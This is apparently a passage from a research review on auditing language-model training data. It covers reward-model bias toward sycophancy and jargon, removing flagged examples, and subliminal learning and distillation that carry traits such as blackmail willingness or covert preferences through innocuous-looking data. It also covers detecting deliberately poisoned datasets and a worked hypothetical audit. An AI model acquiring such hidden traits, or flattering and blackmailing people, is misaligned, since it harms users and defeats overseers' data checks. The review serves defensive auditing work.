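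In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences annotators express from those a dataset can measure. Suppose that in 400 of 1,000 pairs only one response contains a list, and annotators choose that response in 240 of the 400. That is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 65%. If the responses differ in humour in only ten pairs and annotators choose the funnier one in seven, the interval runs from 35% to 93%. The dataset can show that annotators prefer lists, but too few of its pairs differ in humour to show whether they prefer funnier responses.

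If an audit finds no preference for a feature, annotators may not have cared about it, or the paired responses may rarely have differed in it. Reporting the number of pairs that differed would let readers tell which.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* embeds both responses in a preference pair, subtracts one embedding from the other, and uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the difference into features. It then fits a logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds that a response wins. The paper reports that a small number of features account for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. If a few features do account for most of the signal, people could write full codebook entries for the most important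 ones and check them by hand.

Movva and colleagues found a problem similar to the one in Dolci. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot responses is better, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples made models trained on the data much safer, which is good evidence that the original votes had affected model behaviour.

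The regression describes people's choices, while Bhalla and colleagues try to predict how DPO will change a particular model. The two can differ because a model may rely on a feature much more heavily than the people whose choices it learned from.

### When a small preference becomes a strong one

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied this problem in reward models, which learn from preference data to score responses and can then guide a language model's training. They looked at five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

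Ordinary responses differ in many ways, so a reward model that prefers long answers might be responding to the extra information in them. Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For example, they had a language model rewrite a response to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than the first rewrite with the original, so that any general effects of rewriting should be present in both.

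They made 100 such pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. They also tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data. The reward models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs.

A reward model can strongly prefer a feature without being wrong, because people may prefer it too. In the pairs that tested structure, people usually liked the structured response, so the reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of pairs. Across all five features, people slightly preferred responses with less of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while the reward models preferred those with more (0.36). With 100 pairs per feature, the human percentages have a margin of error of up to about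 ten points, so small differences between people and models are uncertain.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, a preference that an auditor might dismiss as too small to matter.

Even a small imbalance can have a large effect on which response wins. Reward models typically learn scores for which

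P(response 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the scores of the two responses. A reward model that learned the 54.4% figure exactly would score a response with jargon about 0.18 higher than an otherwise identical one. That is a small difference, but the response with jargon would have the higher score every time. A language model trained to maximise the score would also have a reason to add jargon whenever doing so cost nothing else. An auditor who sets a minimum size for reporting a difference should therefore set it lower for preference data than the same difference would deserve in pretraining text.

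The study doesn't prove that Skywork caused these preferences. All four reward models were trained on it, with none trained on different data for comparison, and the underlying language models may already have favoured some of the features. The tests also covered only single questions in English, and sycophancy may develop differently over a long conversation.

### Testing whether a model relies on a pattern

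Ravuru and Srivastava ran two tests to see whether BERT and RoBERTa relied on the ten patterns *UNMASK* had found in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The first test uses real examples in which the pattern points to the wrong answer. For instance, a negation in the second sentence is associated with contradiction, but some second sentences with a negation don't contradict the first. If a model labels those examples as contradictions more often than similar examples without a negation, it may be relying on the negation. All ten patterns passed this test for both models.

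Something else in those examples could still be misleading the model, so for the second test GPT-4o rewrites examples without the pattern. A program checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation between the sentences is the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The model counts as relying on the pattern if its predicted probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. Half of the results are below:

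| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change after removal (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
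| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| The first contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

The strength of an association in the data poorly predicted its effect on the models. Sharing more than two words had one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect. It was also by far the most common pattern, present in 88.5% of the examples in which the second sentence followed from the first. Models may learn a common, moderate association more readily than a rare, strong one. An auditor ranking pairs by lift should therefore also consider how much of the training data each pair covers.

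The pattern with an odds ratio of 10 is weaker evidence that models can ignore a strong correlation than Ravuru and Srivastava suggest. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points, more than twice the required minimum, so the result probably failed the significance test instead. The pattern appears in only about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to establish an effect. The evidence on RoBERTa and opposite absolutes is stronger because the measured effect was below three points.

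In film reviews, the method found words such as "stupid" and "excellent" that were strongly associated with negative or positive labels. Removing them while preserving the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions, and none of the 13 patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on two datasets counted as a shortcut. If they had relied on the correlations alone, they would have reported 13 false problems. The small effect of removing the words makes sense because "excellent" is a legitimate sign of a positive review, and the rest of the review usually contains other signs.

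The results for internet comments were more worrying. In CivilComments, removing words for racial, ethnic or religious groups lowered BERT's predicted probability that a comment was toxic by 43 to 52 percentage points. Those figures overstate the effect of each pattern, because the rewriting removed patterns together when they occurred together. If a comment contained both an insult and the name of a religion, removing the insult could account for most of the drop. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a significant effect on BERT. The exception was a pattern of interjections.

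The test depends on how good the rewrites are. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label, but even a good rewrite can change something besides the pattern. BERT and RoBERTa are small models that choose from a few labels, so the particular shortcuts they use are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would learn.

An auditor could apply the same test to a reward model by removing a pattern from a response and checking whether the score falls. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run this test, but they searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference data, and found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in its safety section. Every response that matched the pattern was the preferred one. A reward model trained on data like that might learn to recognise dangerous requests, or just to reward apologies. Scoring the same refusals with and without the apology would help show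 which it had learned.

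## When removing flagged text fails, and what concept tags miss

If an audit has found what causes a behaviour, removing the flagged examples and retraining the model should weaken that behaviour. When researchers tried this with fine-tuning and preference data, it cut one harmful behaviour by more than half but made almost no difference to several ordinary ones. Models also learn some traits from text that has no visible connection to those traits, so a tagger has nothing to flag.

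### Removing examples of broad habits

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported an attempt to remove seven habits that distinguish the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after SFT from the same model before it. The habits included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To save money, they trained a small set of added weights on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT data. They scored every example for its likely contribution to each habit in four ways:

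- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the example and gave it a score.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier of a model's activations, measured how closely the example resembled synthetic responses with the habit.
- An activation method compared how SFT had changed the model's activations on the example and on questions that bring out the habit.
- EK-FAC, a version of a technique called influence functions, estimated how much training on the example had affected the model's answers.

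Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and tested it on 100 questions per habit. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random, since a habit can weaken simply because the model trains on less data. The habit of giving both-sides answers declined as they removed more of the examples that the language model had linked to it, but it declined just as much with random removal.

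Refusal was the only habit that targeted removal clearly reduced more than random removal did. Removing the text the probe flagged also seemed to work for answers that cite ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had probably just failed to become a competent assistant, since it scored like the model before SFT on every other habit too.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2%, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 examples did not make the model use the phrase any less, whichever method was used to choose them. It would help to know how many of the 50 were removed, because Gemini was instructed in the published scoring prompt to ignore the topic and look for patterns such as deference and compliance. The test of bold formatting doesn't have this problem, because Rosser and Lee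 stripped every bold marker from the training examples. The model still used bold in as many responses as before.

The scoring methods did work when the cause was known and concentrated. Fine-tuning on bad advice in one area can make a model misbehave in others, so Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary ones and removed half of the mixture:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
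|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures on ordinary data. SFT may teach the habits through a faint signal spread over all the examples. Or the model may already have the habits as part of an assistant character from earlier training, which almost any SFT data will bring out.

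There is some evidence for the second explanation. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the habits, although refusal did not increase. The later stage of Olmo 3's pretraining had already included the Tulu 3 data, which Ai2 reused in the SFT set. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before that stage, removal worked somewhat better. But another test suggested that SFT did teach the model to validate feelings, so an existing character can't fully explain that habit.

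If the signal is spread over all the SFT data, the auditor needs to look at properties that most examples share, such as which model wrote them. If the behavior came from earlier training, the auditor needs to examine the earlier data. Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with the strange fan fiction in Dolci. They filtered matching examples out of the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more such examples in the SFT data.

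### A harmful behaviour that removal did reduce

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a more successful attempt with OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version refused certain harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. After DPO, it complied with them, but only if they came with such an instruction.

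Goodfire's researchers collected 150 such requests and averaged the difference in activations between the complying and refusing responses. They then calculated the difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their difference matched that average. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused.

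They retrained the model with three changes to the data:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Swapping labels slightly lowered the model's score on a maths benchmark, while the other two changes did not. When Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking worked better than rankings by a language model or a gradient-based method, but both of those worked better when it removed only a few pairs. Scoring the data with the probe cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model. The $30 doesn't include building the probe, which required many responses from both versions of the model.

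Goodfire probably got a better result partly because the behaviour appeared during the stage it edited. The SFT model had refused the requests, so something in DPO must have changed its behaviour. Most of the habits Rosser and Lee studied were probably available to the model before SFT. Preference data also makes a cause easier to isolate, because one response in a pair complies with a request that the other refuses.

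Whether removal works also depends on how many examples can produce the behaviour. Suppose all 25,000 SFT examples are assistant-style responses, and any 2,000 of them are enough to bring out a habit. Removing a quarter still leaves 18,750, more than nine times as many as needed. Compliance with harmful requests may depend on far fewer examples. Refusal was the exception for Rosser and Lee too, and when they added the flagged examples to the coding-only data, the model began refusing again.

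These explanations are plausible but untested, because the two studies also differed in dataset size, training method and model. Before paying for the removal of flagged examples, an auditor can check whether the model showed the behaviour before the training stage in question and whether training on an unrelated slice of the data also produces it. If either is true, removal will probably not help much.

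### Alternatives to deletion

Developers can also keep the examples and change what the model learns from them. They can rebalance the data by giving flagged examples less weight, or correct the reward by replacing *r* with *r* − λ*s*, where *s* measures the unwanted feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. A third option, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. The aim is for the model to associate the trait with the instruction and show it less when the instruction is absent. Bhalla and colleagues compared reward correction and inoculation prompting with filtering and with steering the model's activations during training. For excessive formatting, reward correction and filtering out individual tokens worked best and generally preserved accuracy, but reducing one kind of formatting usually reduced others. For refusals of harmful requests,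 reward correction was the most consistent method in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. None of the methods worked well on the four narrow behaviours found in Dolci. Even the best method for each behaviour produced a statistically reliable reduction only for the invented links, perhaps because the other three are connected to broader behaviours.

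### Traits that pass through unrelated text

All these remedies need something to target. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text is unrelated to the trait. In a study that Anthropic published on its Alignment Science blog, a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way, through data that looks harmless.

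A perfect tagger would correctly find no references to owls in those numbers, so *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that standard audits of training data would miss the signal. One possible mechanism is that the teacher's preference slightly shifts its activations on every text it writes, and training on those texts produces a similar shift in the student.

Scientific American reported that Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected the filtering had left some meaningful references to the trait in the data. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but say the effect occurs without such references. One of them, Cloud, said that even the model that generated the numbers could not identify which ones were associated with a trait better than chance. This is a good reply for lists of numbers, which leave little room for an overlooked hint, but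 it is less convincing for ordinary prose, which can express a preference in many indirect ways.

Subliminal learning happens only if the teacher and student share the same base model, so an auditor can record which model generated each synthetic example and which base model it was built on. If that base model is also the base of the model being trained, the dataset deserves more suspicion than its tags alone suggest.

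### Traits inherited from a different model

Some traits pass between models with different starting points. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines traits Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT, including doubt that the current year is 2026 and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the base version of Flash on different sets of responses to 10,000 prompts from the Olmo SFT data.

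Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not with the original Olmo responses, which came from two other models. The prompts were identical, so the responses must have caused the difference. Students of Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also tended to resemble their teachers on these traits.

The researchers then looked for the responsible examples. For doubts about the date, they picked the 734 prompts for which at least one response mentioned a date:

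| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Does the student doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Removed | Gemini | Yes, almost as much as with all the Gemini responses |

The same pattern held for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. An auditor who flagged these prompts would have identified the right part of the data, but deleting it would have achieved almost nothing. With no examples about dates, the student seems to generalise from Gemini's other responses, whereas the Olmo responses show it a different way to behave. It is still unclear which properties of Gemini's other responses carry the trait. Blackmail was also easier to transfer than doubts about the date. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, was enough to increase blackmail.

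Google DeepMind also notes that estimating the effect of removing a few examples can fail to show that the data as a whole caused a trait. If any large enough subset of the data can produce the trait, no single example matters much, so the estimates will be small.

Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* gives outside researchers a simpler way to replicate this kind of transfer. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that Conmy showed that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass from teacher to student, and that traits can survive the removal of obvious examples.

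Transfer does not always happen, though. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose censorship score was 45 points higher on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls. Models they trained on its answers to improve financial reasoning were no more censored than the American base model. All three work for CTGT, which promotes its own financial models on the same page, so they have an interest in the result. Their result still fits the other evidence, because financial questions rarely elicit political censorship and the students and teacher had different base models.

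### Finding a hidden trait without knowing what it is

In *GhostBusters*, published in November 2026, Rosser and colleagues present GradDiff, an unsupervised method for identifying a trait hidden in training data. They tested it on Phantom Transfer, a collection of responses from a teacher model instructed to like a particular person, country or religion, filtered to remove overt references to that subject. Wang and colleagues used a very similar dataset to make a model favour Reagan.

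The results are summarised in Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a machine-written commentary whose figures therefore need some caution. GradDiff produced a recognisable label for each of the four subjects without being told what to look for:

| Hidden subject | Theme that GradDiff found |
|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | British spelling |
| Catholicism | Devotional language |
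| Ronald Reagan | US politics |
| Joseph Stalin | Soviet history |

A similar method based on activations gave less clear labels. The themes suggest that the data contained faint visible traces in at least some cases. A tagger with a code for British spelling might have found the first one if the auditor had a comparable dataset for measuring the normal rate.

Phantom Transfer includes a clean counterpart for every poisoned response, which an auditor rarely has, and Gemma 3 12B served as both teacher and student. Barlark reports that the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable and warn that their methods were expensive and might be difficult to apply to frontier models. The themes are also only clues. An auditor who sees the theme "US politics" still doesn't know that the data will make the model admire Reagan, and a dataset with no hidden trait could produce the same label.

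Once the subject was known, replacing poisoned responses with their clean counterparts generally worked better than deleting them. Replacing the 1% that the researchers' best method selected cut the rate at which the student mentioned the subject from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% cut it only to 61%. Replacement also worked better in Google DeepMind's experiments, and Goodfire got a larger reduction from swapping labels than from removing pairs. A developer who finds a problem in fine-tuning data should therefore consider writing better responses to the same prompts before deleting the examples.

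### What influence functions can add

Concept tags describe what a text contains. Influence functions instead estimate how much a training example affected a particular output, so they can point to relevant text that has no obvious tag. For a training example *z* and a test output *q*, the score is

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss changes as the weights change, and *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A high score means that training on *z* also makes *q* more likely. *H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

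Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained one small model on the full corpus and another on the corpus after removing every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right and, for each one, counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact. They compared the results with BM25, a standard search method that matches words.

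| What the model had learned | Best share of relevant sentences in the top ten | Did BM25 do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there are" | 86% | No |
| Word order in questions with "which" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | No |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | 30% | Yes, with 100% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% | No |
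| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% | No |

These figures are for the largest models, trained on about 5 billion tokens. The ranking used pairs of test sentences that differed only in the relevant feature, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and scored training sentences by the difference in their influence on the two. An auditor often won't have such pairs, and for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

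Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences under one method mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A search for pairs of tags in the same text would miss those sentences.

Deleting the direct evidence for facts had a limited effect. Of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported well, the Wikipedia model got about 660 right. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned one, and retrained the model. It still got about 400 of the 660 right. It also got right about 160 facts that the original model had gotten wrong, partly because some wrong answers no longer appeared in its training text. The filters may have missed unusual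 names, but the result suggests that a model can often answer correctly without training on a sentence that states the fact.

Influence scores can help find what such filters miss. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for influential sentences that grammatical filters had not matched. Removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

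*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averages scores over groups of documents because scores for single documents are noisy. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of the 576 combinations of a WebOrganizer topic and format, then measured each group's influence on Olmo 3's answers to four benchmarks. The groups that supported SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, were quite different from those that supported the two science benchmarks and a test of social science knowledge.

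To check the scores, they trained the model to forget the most influential documents on a topic and compared the loss in accuracy with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. For SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random ones (95% interval 1.3 to 2.2). The difference was about 0.2 points for two of the other benchmarks, with intervals that included zero. For the fourth, forgetting random documents reduced accuracy slightly more. The scores therefore identified useful documents for only one of the four benchmarks, which is too few for an auditor to rely on them without a similar check.

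The group averages also don't measure how much each group contributed to training. Matlin and colleagues report that the largest group in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but they sampled the two almost equally. If a group of 10,000 documents has ten times the average influence of a group of 10 million, the larger group still contributes 100 times as much in total. The whole project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as one of the pretraining runs for *Alignment Pretraining*, but on newer chips.

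Even so, averaging influence over tags could help an audit that has already found an association. The auditor could measure whether texts tagged with both a nationality and crime have more influence than texts with only one of those tags on the model's tendency to connect the two. If the most influential texts have neither tag, reading some of them may suggest a code that the codebook lacks.

### Negative findings that tags cannot support

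An audit that finds nothing in the tags cannot support the following conclusions:

- **The data will not give the model a certain trait.** The number sequences would pass any search for owls. To test for a trait, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on the data and compare its behaviour with that of a copy trained on similar data from another source. Comparing the two copies' responses with SAE features, or by reading them, might also reveal traits that nobody thought to test for.
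- **The model will lose the trait if developers remove the flagged examples.** Other examples or earlier training may be enough to produce it, as the experiments on feelings and dates suggest. Only retraining can settle this, with random removal as a control.
- **The corpus contains no association with a concept that has no tag.** The tag library may lack the concept, and an SAE may have no feature for it. Correcting the tags with human codes won't help if nobody thought to code the concept.
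- **Synthetic data is safe because every response looks harmless.** A trait may depend on which model wrote the responses. The auditor needs a record of the teacher and its base model, and tests of the teacher for the traits that developers want to avoid.

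## A complete audit worked through with numbers

In this hypothetical audit, the corpus, human codes and results are invented, but the model prices are real. A developer has one million prompt-response pairs for SFT and wants to know whether responses mention fraud more often when the prompt names Norwegians.

The first decision is what to compare those prompts with. Most of the million are about things like code, homework and recipes, where fraud hardly ever comes up. Next to them, prompts about people of almost any nationality would look suspicious. The auditor therefore compares prompts that name Norwegians with prompts that name other nationalities. A search for nationality words and country names finds 6,000 of the first kind and 54,000 of the second. (A prompt that names both counts as Norwegian.)

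This also makes the sampling much easier. A prompt with none of these words can't name a nationality, so the other 940,000 pairs can't contain missed Norwegians.

### Two codes and a pilot

The nationality code applies if the prompt describes anyone as Norwegian or as having another nationality. It excludes languages, food and Norwegian forest cats. The fraud code applies if the response refers to someone deceiving others for gain, including attempts and allegations.

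Two people try out the draft codebook on 200 pairs. A random sample of 200 would contain only about four cases of fraud, so the auditor gets provisional fraud tags from a model and draws 50 pairs from each combination of nationality group and fraud tag.

The coders disagree about fraud in 31 pairs. In 18, the prompt raised the subject, for instance by asking for a story about a Norwegian con artist. The auditor excludes such pairs from the fraud code because the user asked for that content. Another seven contain general warnings, such as advice to tourists about scams, and the revised code includes them. The last six have no common cause, so the auditor doesn't change the wording for them. Following Tai and Li, the auditor logs the old and new wording for each change, the reason for it and the error it should fix.

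The auditor also tries three versions of the tagging prompt on the pilot pairs and keeps the one whose tags best match the codes the two people agreed on. Nobody calculates the association at this stage, so it can't influence which version the auditor keeps.

The same two people then independently code 400 new pairs, 100 from each combination. The auditor decided in advance that each code needs an alpha of at least 0.80. For fraud, the coders both say yes to 110 pairs, both say no to 272 and disagree on 18, which gives an alpha of 0.89 and a positive agreement of 0.92. The nationality code has an alpha of 0.85. The fraud figures would probably be lower in a random sample, where fraud is much rarer. If either code had failed, the auditor would have revised it and drawn 400 fresh pairs.

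### Settings fixed in advance

Before tagging the corpus, the auditor writes down the following decisions and files them with a date:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The odds that a response mentions fraud are higher for Norwegians than for other nationalities |
| Taggers | Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, cheap models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with exact version names |
| Prompt | The wording chosen in the pilot, for both models |
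| Runs | One call per pair, plus three repeats on 1,000 pairs |
| Invalid answers | One retry, after which the pair counts as flagged |
| Flag | At least one model finds fraud |
| Reference sample | 2,000 pairs, drawn by combination of nationality and flag |
| Main result | Corrected odds ratio with a 95% interval |
| Threshold for action | An odds ratio of 1.5 |

Fixing these choices matters because small ones can greatly change the result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports demonstrations in which choices such as the prompt's wording or the model shifted outcomes by 12 to 85 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues found that, even with the seven best models they tested, an analyst could make choices that produced a false difference for about 70% of hypotheses where no real difference existed.

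Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that some recent models no longer let users set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. The repeated runs in this audit measure that variation.

The threshold, an odds ratio of 1.5, is a judgement about how large a difference would matter. If about 2% of responses about other nationalities mention fraud, that ratio means about 3% for Norwegians, or one extra mention per hundred responses. The developer will act if the whole interval is above 1.5 and leave the data alone if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes 1.5, people will code more pairs. Another developer could reasonably choose 1.2 or 2, but should do so before seeing the result.

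### Testing the named hypothesis

The two models tag all one million pairs. Among the 60,000 that matter for this hypothesis, they flag 400 responses about Norwegians and 1,350 about other nationalities. The uncorrected odds ratio is (400/5,600)/(1,350/52,650), or 2.8.

People then code the reference sample in two waves. The first takes 250 pairs from each of the four combinations. The second adds another 1,000, mostly from the unflagged groups, where the first wave shows the greatest uncertainty.

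*Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-wave design for checking medical databases in which both the outcome and the exposure contain errors. On the records of 2,012 HIV patients, checking 200 records this way estimated the odds ratio with 14% less variance than drawing equally from the four combinations of outcome and exposure, and 86% less than simple random sampling. The design checks at least 10 records from each combination, because the errors in a combination can't be estimated if none of its records are checked. The paper's method fits a statistical model of the errors, while this audit weights each group up to its full size.

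| Prompt names | Flagged for fraud | Pairs | Coded by people | Nationality confirmed | Of those, fraud confirmed | Estimated fraud cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | Yes | 400 | 400 | 380 | 210 | 210 |
| Norwegians | No | 5,600 | 500 | 475 | 2 | 22 |
| Others | Yes | 1,350 | 300 | 285 | 200 | 900 |
| Others | No | 52,650 | 800 | 760 | 2 | 132 |

When prompts about salmon and cats are excluded, an estimated 232 of 5,700 responses about Norwegians mention fraud (4.1%), compared with 1,032 of 51,300 about others (2.0%). The corrected odds ratio is 2.1, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.6. The association is real but weaker than the tags suggested, because a larger share of the models' fraud flags were wrong for Norwegians. Among prompts with a confirmed nationality, people agreed with 55% of the flags for Norwegians and 70% of those for others.

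About 93% of the variance comes from the two unflagged groups, in which people found only four cases of fraud. Each of the two cases in the last row represents about 66 responses. If one of them were a coding mistake, the odds ratio would rise from 2.1 to 2.2, so a second person checks all four. Even so, the design gives a far more precise estimate than a simple random sample of 2,000 of the 60,000 pairs. That sample would have contained about eight Norwegian fraud cases and given an interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.6.

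The auditor also repeats the calculation without each component dataset in turn, to check whether the association comes from just one of them.

### Searching for everything else

The test above is confirmatory because the auditor named the hypothesis before looking at the data. The exploratory part has no hypothesis. One of the models lists up to 15 tags for each prompt and up to 15 for each response, and the auditor merges them into a library of 2,000 prompt tags and 2,000 response tags. That makes four million possible pairs of one prompt tag and one response tag.

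The auditor splits the corpus in half, keeping each component dataset and each group of near-copies within one half. A search of the first half, with false-discovery control and a minimum lift of 2, gives 300 candidates. In the unsearched second half, each candidate must pass a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/300, or about 0.00017, and reach the minimum lift again. Suppose 180 do. People then read 40 examples of each of the ten that seem most important. Forty examples are enough to catch a tag that is usually wrong, but too few to estimate a corrected odds ratio.

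The report should present these ten as leads. If one of them links Norwegians to tax evasion, the auditor would need a codebook entry, a reference sample and preferably new data before giving it the same weight as the fraud result. If the search also links Norwegians to fraud, that would not count as a second confirmation, because the search uses the same texts.

### Planting associations to measure sensitivity

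If the search finds nothing of concern, the developer can estimate how much it might have missed by planting known associations and counting how many the search recovers. Jiang and colleagues did this on a small scale to compare search methods.

A colleague outside the audit team plants 20 associations in a copy of the corpus. For each one, the colleague picks a concept found in 5,000 prompts and another found in 1% of responses. By chance, the two would appear together in about 50 prompt-response pairs. The colleague has a language model work the second concept into another 100 responses to those prompts, which raises the total to about 150 pairs and gives a lift of about 3.

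The auditor searches this copy without knowing what was planted in it. An association counts as recovered only if it passes both halves of the search and the auditor describes it correctly after reading examples. The colleague then reveals the list and removes the planted text. Only the 2,000 altered responses need new tags.

Suppose the auditor recovers 17 of the 20 planted associations. The estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 97%. The search would miss about one in seven associations like these, and possibly more than one in three. Even recovering all 20 would put the lower limit at only 83%. Recovering 85 out of 100 would narrow the interval to about 76% to 91%, but planting 100 would take much more reading, though little extra computing.

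The result applies only to a lift of about 3. A second set of 20 at a lift of 1.5 would show how quickly sensitivity falls as lift decreases.

Natural associations may be harder to find than planted ones for several reasons. A language model asked to mention fraud will probably use the word "fraud", while a natural response may describe an invoice for work that nobody did. Planted passages are also likely to resemble one another, so a tagger may handle them all equally well. Natural associations are often mixed up with a topic or source that hides them. And if the colleague takes the concepts from the tag library, the test can't reveal anything about concepts the library lacks.

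The colleague can make the test harder by using several models and human writers, and by choosing some concepts from outside the library. The colleague can also create associations by removing existing responses instead of writing new ones. If 50 of 5,000 responses to prompts about gardening mention lawsuits, removing 3,333 of the other 4,950 raises the share from 1% to 3%. All the remaining text is natural, but the association depends on only 50 pairs. Even with these changes, the planted associations aren't a random sample of natural ones, so 85% is best read as an optimistic estimate.

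### Three possible results

With the results above, the interval of 1.6 to 2.6 lies entirely above the threshold, so there is a clear association. An honest report would say:

> In this corpus, 4.1% of responses mention fraud when the prompt names Norwegians, compared with 2.0% when it names other nationalities. The corrected odds ratio is 2.1 (95% interval 1.6 to 2.6), which exceeds the threshold of 1.5 set beforehand. The audit did not test whether a model trained on the data learns this correlation.

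Now suppose the tags are the same, but people confirm fraud in only 90 of the 400 flagged responses about Norwegians. The corrected odds ratio falls to 0.98. The 2.8 from the tags was then entirely the taggers' doing. The report would say:

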